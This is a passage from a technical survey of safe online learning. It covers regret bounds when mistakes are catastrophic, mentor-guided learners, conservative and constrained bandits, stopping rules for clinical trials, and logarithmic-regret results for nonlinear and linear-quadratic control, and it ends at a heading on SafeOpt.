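$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{T}$$

which is one in a thousand after a thousand rounds. In this setting, logarithmic regret is compatible with almost certain catastrophe.

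Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with a human or other supervisor, called the mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, m_t) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, a_t)$$

Here x is the situation in round t, m the mentor's action, a the learner's action and μ the payoff. Plaut and colleagues require the expected value of this total to tend to zero as T grows, whereas ordinary sublinear regret only makes the average per round tend to zero. With a perfectly safe mentor, the total cannot shrink during a run, because later actions cannot cancel risks already taken. The total can still be smaller when a longer run is planned, because the learner is then more careful from the start.

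The value of this guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. Over 10,000 decisions, a mentor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decision has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a learner with a regret of 0.02 has an 88% chance. If the mentor's risk is 1 in 1,000, the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so even a very bad learner has a regret close to zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application.

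### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The task would be easy if the learner asked the mentor what to do in every round, but then the mentor would be making every decision. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the share of rounds with a question to tend to zero. They prove that a learner that asks this rarely cannot guarantee safety in general. The worst-case regret of any such learner tends to 1, so there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

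In the proof, each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, and about half of its guesses are wrong. With the risk levels in the proof, a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. It never discovers its mistakes because it sees neither the payoffs nor the risks.

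Two assumptions make the problem solvable, one of which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. They assume that an action the mentor has shown in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. A later paper by the group gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks if they are otherwise alike.

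The other assumption is that the designer knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rules "operate if the spot is wider than c", with one rule for each c, have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on a small spot but not on a larger one. For a class with a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out, so that no narrow range of them occurs too often. A class with a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, doesn't need this condition, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for the rules about spots.

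With these assumptions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every policy in a finite approximation of the class the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a fixed probability and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In rounds without such a question, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. If the mentor has shown that action in a similar enough situation, take it. Otherwise ask the mentor and remember the answer.

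The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each departure can be. If one number describes each situation, then over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 wrong choices. Each adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total regret is about 0.01. The learner also asks roughly 100,000 questions. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, which is too much risk and too much supervision for most uses.

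### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

A robot must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to learners that must do both in an environment with traps and no resets. Regret compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and the learner's first action leads to a state that gives 0 forever, the regret after T steps is T − 1. Regret therefore includes all the reward the learner loses by entering a trap.

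The proof builds on the earlier result. Here local generalization means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The learner therefore has only a small total chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Such a departure can add at most about T to the loss, so the expected loss is at most about T times a quantity that tends to zero. The regret is therefore sublinear, although it does not vanish. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

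When n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 with n = 1 and 530,000 with n = 10, while ln T is about 14. The traps do not seem to be the reason for this slow rate, since Plaut and colleagues report that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumes that the learner can always recover, has the same exponent.

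Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a computationally intensive approximation of the policy class and a complete view of the current state. It also needs a perfect measure of how far a new state is from familiar ones. For a robot with cameras, this means reliably detecting unfamiliar scenes, which remains a major open problem.

### Advisors and ways back

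Plaut and colleagues' learner aims only to match its mentor. Kosoy shows that a learner can do better than its advisor if the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best action with at least some small probability in every state. A surgeon who uses only safe techniques, and the best of them one time in twenty, would meet both conditions.

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it treats the action as safe. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, with a small risk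 of dropping the true one.

For an effective horizon of a million rounds, Kosoy's bounds are of order 32,000 for the regret and 32 for the number of times the advisor has to act. The regret bound grows much faster than logarithmically with the horizon, and both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses N, roughly like N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, which makes the regret bound larger than the total reward available. The theorem therefore shows that learning among traps is possible in principle if the designer's short list of hypotheses includes the true environment.

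Other researchers try to do without a supervisor. Moldovan and Abbeel argued in 2012 that a learner should explore only where it can expect to return. A robot following this rule would enter a room only if its model of the environment predicted that it could get out again. That prediction depends on information from its designers or its own past observations, so a door that locks behind the robot could still trap it. Plaut and colleagues describe the approach as Bayesian, meaning that the learner starts with probabilities for the possible environments, and note that it has no regret bound.

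Plaut and colleagues also mention a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and others that learns from recorded runs which changes are irreversible. If one state always comes before another, the change from the first to the second is probably irreversible. This method has no formal regret guarantee either. It needs records in which something has already gone wrong, so it suits a simulator or a fleet with past failures better than a single prototype.

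## Limiting harm while the system learns

Suppose treatment A cures 70% of patients but causes a serious side effect in 20%, while B cures 60% and causes it in 5%. The hospital wants no patient to receive a treatment with a side-effect rate above 10%. A learner that counts only cures will eventually choose A almost every time, and a logarithmic regret bound guarantees that it gets there quickly. Because every use of A breaks the hospital's limit, a learner with lower regret breaks it more often. In a typical run, UCB1 gives A to about 750 of the first 1,000 patients and to almost everyone after that.

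A regret theorem protects a safety limit only if it includes that limit. Some theorems guarantee that the learner's total reward stays close to that of current practice. Others bound the total amount by which the learner exceeds a limit, or guarantee that it stays within the limit in every round.

### Staying near the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, start from a company that wants to test new web pages but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their requirement is

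$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t$$

where μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline action and α is the share of it that the company is willing to lose. Because the condition applies at every t, the learner cannot lose heavily at first and make up for it later.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows for a hospital:

1. For each new treatment, compute an upper and a lower confidence limit on the cure rate. The lower limit is never below zero.
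2. Pick the treatment with the highest upper limit as the candidate for the next patient.
3. Add up the lower limits of the treatments given so far and of the candidate, counting each baseline patient at the known baseline rate.
4. If the total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, give the candidate. Otherwise give the baseline treatment.

Ignoring side effects, suppose B is the standard treatment, A is new and α is 5%. The requirement is then 0.57 cures per patient. Each patient on B adds 0.03 to the surplus, while each patient on A uses up 0.57 as long as A is assumed to cure no one. Nineteen patients on B therefore add enough surplus for one patient on A, so 5 of the first 100 patients may receive A.

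The allowance grows as results come in, because the algorithm also revises its estimate for the earlier patients on A. A rough calculation assumes average luck, 95% confidence and confidence intervals half as wide as the paper's, since cures vary less than its theorem allows for. Under these assumptions, the hundredth patient to receive A is about the 630th in the trial, and the algorithm never has to use B after about patient 770. By that point about 580 patients have received B, resulting in about 58 fewer expected cures than if everyone had received A.

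Wu and colleagues prove that the requirement adds regret of order KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new actions and L grows like ln T. Regret can therefore stay logarithmic, but halving the allowance α doubles the added term. The constants are again large. For A and B, the bound is over 12,000 lost cures in a trial of 10,000 patients, although such a trial could lose at most 1,000. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 156,000 patients.

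A simpler method is to use the baseline until the surplus can cover any later losses, then explore freely. That multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 33 in this example, instead of adding a term to it. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some problems, every algorithm has regret of order K/(αμ₀), even if the requirement applies only in the last round. Conservative UCB is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

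The requirement applies to the total number of cures, so it doesn't protect individual patients. If the hospital counted 10,000 earlier patients on B, it would have a surplus of 300 cures. It could give 526 patients in a row a treatment that cures nobody and still meet the requirement. Conservative UCB would drop such a treatment after about 16 patients, but another algorithm with the same guarantee might not.

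The requirement also concerns expected reward, which an operator cannot read from the records. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward actually received, but assumes that the baseline always earns a known, constant reward, so this approach does not carry over to robots whose baseline reward varies. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learner can guarantee never to earn less than the baseline would actually have earned, because even a learner that copied the baseline exactly could have worse luck. The paper adds that switching back to the baseline may not rebuild the surplus at once, since a robot that has reached a bad position while exploring must first get out of it.

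### Baselines with nonlinear models

Treatments often work differently in different patients. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the baseline requirement to rewards that are a linear function of known features, such as age and weight. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended the requirement to nonlinear functions, including neural networks.

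Their learner predicts the cost of each action, for example the probability that the patient is not cured, and makes actions with higher predicted costs less likely to be drawn. It uses the drawn action only if the predicted total cost, plus a safety margin, is at most 1 + α times the baseline's total. With neural networks, the regret is of order √(KT ln T) + K(ln T)/α. The requirement again adds only a logarithmic term, but the total regret is no longer logarithmic.

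The theorem assumes that the true costs follow some function the model can represent, and that the designer knows the baseline's expected costs or has an unbiased estimate of them. The safety margin is at least

$$16\sqrt{m\,(1 + \ln(4/\delta))}$$

after m exploratory actions. With a baseline failure rate of 40%, an allowance of 5% and δ = 5%, the hospital saves up 0.02 failures per patient. If the model predicts the same failure rate for A as for B, the second patient on A has to wait until about patient 1,850, and the 101st until about patient 18,500. Deb and colleagues report that their algorithms outperformed earlier conservative methods on real data. For a short trial, however, the proven margin leaves almost no room to learn, and a designer who shrinks it gives up the proof.

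### When slack cancels violations

The baseline requirement is about reward, so it does not limit side effects unless the designer counts them in the reward. Researchers usually model a separate limit as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the learner maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a threshold τ. They then measure how much the learner exceeds the threshold, and the total can be calculated in two ways:

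$$V_{\text{net}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-\tau), \qquad V_{\text{positive}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\ c_t-\tau)$$

Here c_t is the expected cost in round t. Suppose the learner gives A to every third patient and B to the others. Each patient on A exceeds the 10% limit by 10 percentage points, and each patient on B is 5 points below it. The net violation is zero, although a third of the patients face twice the permitted risk. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the positive violation is about 33.

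*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens in practice with primal-dual algorithms, which are popular because they are fast and work with large models. Such an algorithm puts a weight on the safety cost. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is safely within it, so the policy can swing between too risky and too cautious. The average of these policies over time approaches the best safe policy, but the individual policies the algorithm uses may not.

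Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding terms that reward randomness in the policy and keep the penalty weight on violations from growing too large. They prove that regret and violation then both grow sublinearly, even when good episodes cannot cancel out bad ones, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. In simulations of simple environments, the algorithms without the added terms did not achieve this.

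Slack can also cancel violations within a randomised policy. If the limit applies to the policy's average risk, the best policy in the example gives A with probability one third, which brings the average risk to exactly 10%. Compared with that policy, a learner that gave everyone B would have a regret of 33 cures per thousand patients. To keep regret low, the learner must therefore keep exposing about a third of patients to a 20% risk. Counting violations by policy would not detect this exposure, because the policy's average risk is within the limit.

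### Logarithmic regret with logarithmic risk

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, rule out both forms of cancellation by scoring each treatment given. Each patient adds to the total either the treatment's shortfall in cure rate or its risk above the limit, whichever is larger, so a high cure rate does not offset excess risk.

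Their algorithm keeps a list of treatments that might still be safe, meaning that the lower confidence limit on their risk is below the threshold. It gives the treatment on this list with the highest upper limit on its cure rate. A stays on the list until enough patients have had side effects. Chen and colleagues prove that both the regret and the expected number of patients on unsafe treatments grow only logarithmically. For A, the main term of the bound on that number is

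$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(0.20,\,0.10)} \approx 22.5\,\ln T$$

which is about 156 patients in the first 1,000 and 207 in the first 10,000. About 41 of those 207 would have a serious side effect, compared with 21 at the permitted rate.

The number of patients exposed to A keeps growing because A would be the best permitted treatment if its true risk were just below 10%, so the learner has to keep checking. Chen and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Lai–Robbins lower bound, under the same kind of condition on the algorithm. For A, its main term in the long run is also 22.5 ln T. An algorithm that learns efficiently without knowing which treatments are safe therefore cannot avoid violations that grow logarithmically. If a hospital cannot accept 156 exposed patients, this slow growth does not make the algorithm acceptable.

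Chen and colleagues also simulated their methods with results from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug at doses of 0, 25, 75, 150 and 300 mg. They set the limit on the infection rate at 21%, which made 75 mg the best permitted dose. The 25 mg and 300 mg doses were unsafe, with infection rates of 26% and 29%. The main term of the bound on the number of unsafe doses given is 81 ln T, or about 560 for the first 1,000 patients. Most of that comes from the 300 mg dose, which worked better than 75 mg, so the learner could rule it out only by observing infections.

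In another simulation, with four actions and 50,000 rounds, their method used unsafe actions about 550 times. Two earlier methods that limit only a total or a policy's average used them at least 8,000 times.

A continuous dose makes the limit harder to respect. If benefit and risk both rise with the dose, the best permitted dose is exactly at the limit, so small errors put some patients above it. *Constrained Learning in the Bandit Setting* (Chen, 2024) proves logarithmic regret on reward for linear models, but the violation can grow at a rate between ln T and √T.

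### Limits in multi-step tasks

In a task with several steps, a robot could offset a dangerous movement with careful ones in the same episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* by applying the limit to every step. They count an action as safe only if its expected cost is below the limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. Turning into a passage with no safe way forward is therefore unsafe, even if the turn itself is harmless.

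The algorithm does not need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from the starting state. With K episodes, S states, A actions and H steps, the positive violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², ignoring logarithmic factors. When every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the violation grows only as a power of ln K. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, S²AH² equals 4 million. A robot that broke the limit as badly as possible at every step would need at least 400,000 episodes to reach that total.

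Safety limits can also make the rest of the learning easier. Zuo and colleagues show that if the limits rule out the unpredictable parts of the environment, the learner has less randomness to average out. On a fixed problem where the total reward of every safe policy is perfectly predictable, regret grows no faster than a power of ln K. A lower bound in the paper shows that the learner still has to find out which actions are unsafe.

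In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm may use unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability every later policy meets the limits. If they all do, the total violation is at most the number of episodes in that phase times the largest possible violation per episode, however long the robot runs afterwards. An operator can plan for this phase with a simulator, padding or close supervision, which is harder when violations can recur at any time.

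Ruling out small violations can require many more training episodes than allowing them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to recommend a policy at the end of training. These bounds do not guarantee safety during training. The bound is SAH³/ε² if the recommended policy may exceed the limits by up to ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed them at all, where ζ measures how much room the limits leave. For the same problem size with ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement rises from 400,000 episodes to 40 million when ζ = 1 and to 4 billion when ζ = 0.1.

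### Limits that hold in every round

Some theorems guarantee, with high probability, that the learner will not break the limit in any round. The learner then needs an initial set of actions known to be safe, without which learning is impossible, according to Sridharan and Yoo (2024) in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Their learner also needs a measurement of the safety cost, which may be noisy, and a model that connects the risk of one action to the risk of others.

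Suppose a drug's side-effect rate is proportional to the dose, and the limit is 10%. Doctors know 10 mg is safe, and results at that dose show the rate is between 0.4% and 0.5% per milligram. Every dose up to 20 mg is then safe for any rate in that range, while doses between 20 and 25 mg are safe only for some of those rates. The learner may move up to 20 mg, collect more data there and narrow the range again. If the drug's risk jumps above 15 mg, the model is wrong and the guarantee fails.

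No such model links two unrelated drugs, A and B. Results on B give no information about the side effects of A, so a learner that must never give an unsafe treatment can never try A. Theorems for separate actions avoid this problem by applying the limit to a random choice among actions instead of to each action. In Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, a strategy is safe if its expected cost, averaged over the random choice of action, is below the threshold. The designer must supply a strategy whose expected cost is known and is below the threshold by some margin.

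If B's risk is known to be 5%, the learner can give A with probability 5.3% even though A might harm everyone, because the average risk would still be only 10%. As it learns that A's risk is 20%, it can raise that probability to one third. The average risk stays within the limit in every round, but each patient who receives A still runs a 20% risk. An assessor should therefore check whether a limit that holds in "every round" applies to the action taken or to the probabilities used to choose it.

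These guarantees also reduce the reward a learner can earn. The regret bound of Genalti and colleagues contains an extra term that grows with the difference between the known safe strategy and the best one, and they prove a lower bound showing that this term is unavoidable. Sridharan and Yoo measure how much reward a learner must give up to gain information about the limit. If that amount stays large on average, no safe learner's average regret can tend to zero. For linear limits, their algorithm achieves regret of order √T.

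Conditions must also be reasonably stable. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and others that if rewards and safety costs can both change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation. Even a learner that meets the safety limit may harm people. If the limit is a 10% side-effect rate, a treatment exactly at that limit is expected to affect 100 of 1,000 patients.

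### What an operator can observe

Regret cannot serve as a warning signal, because calculating it requires the true cure rates, which nobody knows. An estimate based on the observed rates can miss the loss entirely. If the learner drops the better treatment, A, after a few early failures, B has the higher observed cure rate, so the estimated regret per later patient is zero, although the true loss is 0.10 cures per patient.

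An operator can instead track how cures compare with the baseline, the side effects of each treatment, and the share of patients who don't receive the treatment with the best record. Before the first patient is treated, the operator can set a threshold for each measure at which the learner stops.

For cures, a stopping rule can start from the surplus used by Conservative UCB. With a baseline of 60% and an allowance of 5%, the learner should produce at least 57 expected cures per 100 patients. Actual cures vary by chance, so the stopping threshold has to be lower. Suppose the hospital checks after every 100 patients up to 1,000 and accepts a false-alarm chance of about 0.5% at each check. Under a normal approximation, it would stop at 44 or fewer cures after 100 patients, 256 or fewer after 500, and 529 or fewer after 1,000. The chance of any false alarm is then at most about 5%. Checking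 more often with the same thresholds would raise that chance.

This test detects large losses faster than modest ones. A learner that cured only 20% of patients would almost certainly fail the first check, after losing 40 expected cures compared with B. One that cured 50% would have a little over a 70% chance of being stopped by patient 500, by which point it would have lost 50 expected cures. Because the test stops a learner only after strong evidence of harm, it works best together with a rule like Conservative UCB's, which restricts exploration until there is evidence that the hospital can tolerate the possible losses.

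Side effects need a separate count for each treatment. If a third of the patients receive A and the rest B, the overall rate is exactly 10%, and a test on all patients together would rarely stop the trial. For A alone, three checks could look like this:

| Patients on A | Stop using A at | Chance of reaching it if the risk is 10% | Chance if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 side effects | 1.1% | 20% |
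| 50 | 11 side effects | 0.9% | 42% |
| 100 | 18 side effects | 1.0% | 73% |

A treatment at the permitted limit has at most about a 3% chance of being stopped by mistake. One with twice the permitted risk has at least a 73% chance of being stopped within 100 patients, about 20 of whom will have had a serious side effect. For a fatal side effect, the hospital would set much lower thresholds and accept more false alarms.

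The developer can check whether the learner is behaving as the logarithmic regret bound implies by tracking the share of its actions that are exploratory, which should fall over time. If the share stays high or rises again, the treatments may be nearly equal, or their effects may be changing. To decide what counts as too high, the developer can simulate the planned trial and choose a share that only 1% of runs exceed. A very low share doesn't prove that the learner has succeeded, because a learner that has wrongly dropped the best treatment also explores very little.

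When any threshold is reached, all new patients receive the baseline treatment, and people decide whether the learner may restart. Delayed outcomes weaken this protection. If a cure takes three months to confirm and ten patients arrive each week, the hospital will treat about 130 patients before it has the first result. It can slow enrolment or limit how many patients on new treatments are still awaiting results.

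The baseline may also change. If sicker patients start to arrive, cure rates will fall under any treatment, and a comparison with old records will make the learner look responsible. Assigning a random tenth of patients to B throughout the trial gives a current comparison, but it is imprecise. With 100 such patients, the standard error of B's observed cure rate is about 5 percentage points.

For a robot, the threshold must also leave time to recover. Stopping the learner helps only if the baseline controller can still bring the robot back to safety from its current state, so the operator should test that controller from the states the learner is likely to reach.

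## Judging a claim about a learning robot

The theorem that Wang and colleagues prove in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* concerns a system whose equations contain a few unknown numbers, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. In each step, the state x changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \varphi^*) + w_t$$

where u is the command, w is random noise and φ* is the list of unknown numbers. The learner knows the function f. It controls the system for T episodes of H steps each and always starts from the same state. (The paper itself writes N for the number of episodes and T for the number of steps.) Regret is the learner's expected cost minus that of the best policy in a class the designer has chosen, such as all neural networks of a given size.

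### Two phases

The algorithm explores first and then relies on its current estimate:

1. Run an exploration policy, such as random commands, for T₀ episodes.
2. Find the values of the unknown numbers that best predict the recorded movements. Draw a ball of radius r around them.
3. Compute the policy that would be best if the current estimate were exactly right, and run it for one episode.
4. Shift the estimate slightly towards values that would have predicted this episode better. If it leaves the ball, move it to the nearest point inside. Then return to step 3.

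Engineers call step 3 "certainty equivalence". The second phase includes no deliberate exploration, so it works only if ordinary operation keeps supplying useful data. If it does, the squared error of the estimate falls like 1/i after i episodes. The regret added in each episode is proportional to that squared error, so total regret grows like ln T, as it does for any curved loss.

### Where the burn-in enters the bound

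The theorem bounds expected regret by

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le C H \ln T + H L\, T_0$$

where L limits the average cost per step and C does not depend on T or H. The second term is the burn-in. It charges every exploration episode at the highest expected cost that the assumptions allow.

The theorem holds only if the burn-in T₀ exceeds a polynomial in ln T, the number of unknowns, the noise level and several other quantities. Even with the shortest permitted burn-in, regret is therefore polylogarithmic, meaning it grows like some power of ln T. The power matters at realistic horizons, since (ln T)² is larger than √T until about 5,500 episodes.

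Wang and colleagues don't specify the coefficients and degrees of these polynomials, so nobody can calculate the bound for a particular robot. The burn-in could be much larger than the logarithmic term. For example, if 100 of 3,000 episodes were burn-in and C equaled L, the logarithmic term would equal 8 episodes at full cost and the burn-in would equal 100.

The bound also limits only the average regret over runs. In the proof, the ball fails to contain the true values with probability at most 1/T. Step 4 keeps the estimate inside the ball, so in such a run the estimate can never reach the true values, and the learner may perform badly in every remaining episode. These runs add at most HL to the expected regret, but a single one could have a regret T times as large.

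### What the theorem requires of the robot

If a designer's model of a robot arm leaves out the slack in its gears, f is wrong and the theorem guarantees nothing. The next state must also depend smoothly on the command and the unknown numbers. A foot striking the ground usually breaks this condition, because a tiny change in the command can decide whether contact happens in that time step.

The policies must be smooth too, and the best policy must change smoothly with the estimate near the true values. The second requirement holds if the best policy is unique and the cost function curves upwards on every side of it. A robot that can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right has no unique best policy, so a small change in the estimate could switch the best policy from one side to the other.

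The assumption of bounded costs conflicts most directly with the paper's concern about catastrophic mistakes. An episode may cost at most HL on average under every policy in the class and under the exploration policy, and the average squared cost has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues explain that this lets the learner occasionally use bad policies without too much extra cost, and the reset confines each loss to its own episode. If random commands are likely to wreck the robot, and losing it counts as much as 1,000 bad episodes, L rises about a thousandfold, and so does the burn-in term.

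The exploration policy must produce data that identify all the unknown numbers. Bounded random commands are enough for a broad class of smooth systems, though the constant that relates prediction errors to errors in the unknown numbers may be very large. The assumption does not require the exploration policy to be safe, and random commands usually make a walking robot fall over.

The designer also has to supply r and a number μ, whose permitted values depend on the unknown system. The shift in step 4 has a size proportional to 8/(μi) in the i-th episode of the second phase, so the shifts are too small if μ is too high. For example, if μ is 100 times too high and the prediction error curves as weakly as the proof allows, then without noise the error in the estimate would shrink by only about 14% in 1,000 episodes. If μ is too low, the theorem still applies, but the constant C grows.

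### Persistent excitation

The number μ measures how much the robot reveals about itself under the best policy. Control engineers call a policy *persistently exciting* if the data it produces identify every unknown number. Formally, the theorem requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} Df_t^{\top} Df_t\right] \succeq \mu I, \qquad \mu > 0$$

where Df contains the sensitivities of the next state to each unknown number, and the average is over episodes under the best policy. The inequality means that no combination of changes in the unknown numbers leaves all the predictions unchanged, at least for small changes.

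The data a robot collects under its current controller may not be enough to find the best one. Suppose a cart's speed v follows the rule "next speed = av + bu + noise", and the controller brakes in proportion to the speed, with u = −0.6v, a braking factor of 0.6. The next speed is then 0.7v plus noise whether a = 1 and b = 0.5 or a = 1.06 and b = 0.6, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two carts. Yet the braking factor that minimizes the average of v² + 1.94u² is 0.60 for the first cart and 0.67 for the second.

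If the designer knows b, the problem disappears, because only one value of a then gives a factor of 0.7. If the designer knows a instead, they can work out b from the same data, but only while the controller brakes. If the best policy were to do nothing, the cart would never respond to a command, so its records would contain no information about b.

### When the logarithm is unavailable

The cart is the simplest case of the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard problem in control. If x is the state and u is the command, the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where A and B are matrices, and the cost is quadratic in x and u. The learner runs without resets, so each control step counts as a round.

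*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that regret grows with the square root of time when both matrices are unknown. Many researchers had hoped for logarithmic regret because the cost function is curved. The proof of the lower bound uses pairs of systems, like the two carts, that behave identically under the best controller for one of them. The learner has to deviate from that controller to tell them apart, which adds to its regret.

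A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner adds random commands with variance s. Ignoring constants, this raises regret by sT over T steps and reduces the squared error of the estimate to 1/(sT). Acting on that estimate for T steps raises regret by another 1/s. The sum sT + 1/s is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T, or 2,000 for a million steps.

No algorithm can improve on this rate for all such systems. Simchowitz and Foster show that for any algorithm and any sufficiently regular system, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √(m²nT), where m is the number of commands and n the number of state variables. Certainty equivalence with added random noise achieves this order. For an arm with 7 motors and 14 state variables, the factor multiplying √T is about 26, ignoring constants and logarithms.

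Regret can grow more slowly than √T if the designer already knows part of the system. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, prove expected regret of order (ln T)² in two cases. In the first, the designer knows B, and the noise that disturbs the system provides enough variation to learn A. In the second, the designer knows A, and the best controller responds to the state in enough directions to reveal B. If the best controller does almost nothing, regret is again at least of order √T, even with a single state variable and a known A. For a million steps, (ln T)² is 191 and √T is 1,000. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes a million steps in under three hours, so the rate matters sooner for a robot than in a clinical trial.

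The learner must start with a controller known to be stable. It uses this controller during a warm-up, then re-estimates the unknown matrix at intervals that quadruple in length. If the state or the strength of the new controller exceeds a limit, the learner permanently returns to the initial controller. Cassel and colleagues explain that earlier analyses always left a small chance of very large, possibly exponentially large, regret. At 100 steps per second, a state that grows by 10% per step is about 190 million times as large after two seconds, and a real robot would have hit something long before then. The abort rule bounds the average regret, but the paper leaves open whether the same bound holds with high probability.

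Physical knowledge can help even when neither matrix is fully known. Suppose a cart has an unknown mass M, a known friction coefficient c and a time step h. Then a = 1 − hc/M and b = h/M, so both are unknown. Under the controller u = −kv, the next speed is (1 − h(c + k)/M)v plus noise, so M can be estimated from the observed speeds because everything else is known. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) gives a general condition for linear systems: any small change in the unknown numbers that would alter the best controller must also alter how the system behaves under the controller that was best before the change. If the best controller depends on the unknown numbers to first order, this condition is necessary and sufficient for logarithmic regret, under the paper's noise assumptions. If it doesn't depend on them to first order, even bounded regret is possible.

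For nonlinear systems without persistent excitation, Wang and colleagues offer a slower algorithm that explores for √T episodes, then computes one policy and uses it for the rest of the run. The squared error after √T episodes is of order 1/√T, so the remaining episodes lose about T × 1/√T = √T in total. The designer has to choose between the two algorithms without knowing the best policy, and so without knowing whether that policy is persistently exciting. Wang and colleagues leave a method for detecting this automatically to future work.

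### Two simulations and no hardware

Wang and colleagues tested the faster algorithm in two simulations. In the first, the controller has to hold a point near the origin while something at an unknown location pushes the point away. The second is the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright.

| | Pushed point | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers | 2 | 5 |
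| Episodes per run | 3,000 | 300 |
| Steps per episode | 10 | 20 (4 seconds) |
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Burn-in episodes, set by hand | 100 | 1 |
| Radius of the ball, set by hand | 0.2 | 1 |

On the first task, regret grew much more slowly after the 100 burn-in episodes and then appeared to grow like a polynomial in ln T, as the theorem predicts. On the cart-pole task, the cost quickly approached that of a controller trained on the true system, and regret grew more slowly than linearly. But a plot of regret against the logarithm of the number of episodes did not show the linear growth seen in the first task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to neural network training that did not find the exact best policy for each estimate.

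The cart-pole test departs from the theorem in other ways. Its neural networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the policies are not smooth. Its step size, 100/(100 + i), falls only to a quarter of its initial value over 300 episodes, while the theorem's would fall to about a three-hundredth. The simulation therefore supports the general idea of learning without deliberate exploration more than it supports the theorem's rate.

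Thirty runs are also too few to show how often the ball misses the true values. Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 episodes to measure the cost of each cart-pole controller. Running that many on a real cart would take about 11 hours per controller.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to test

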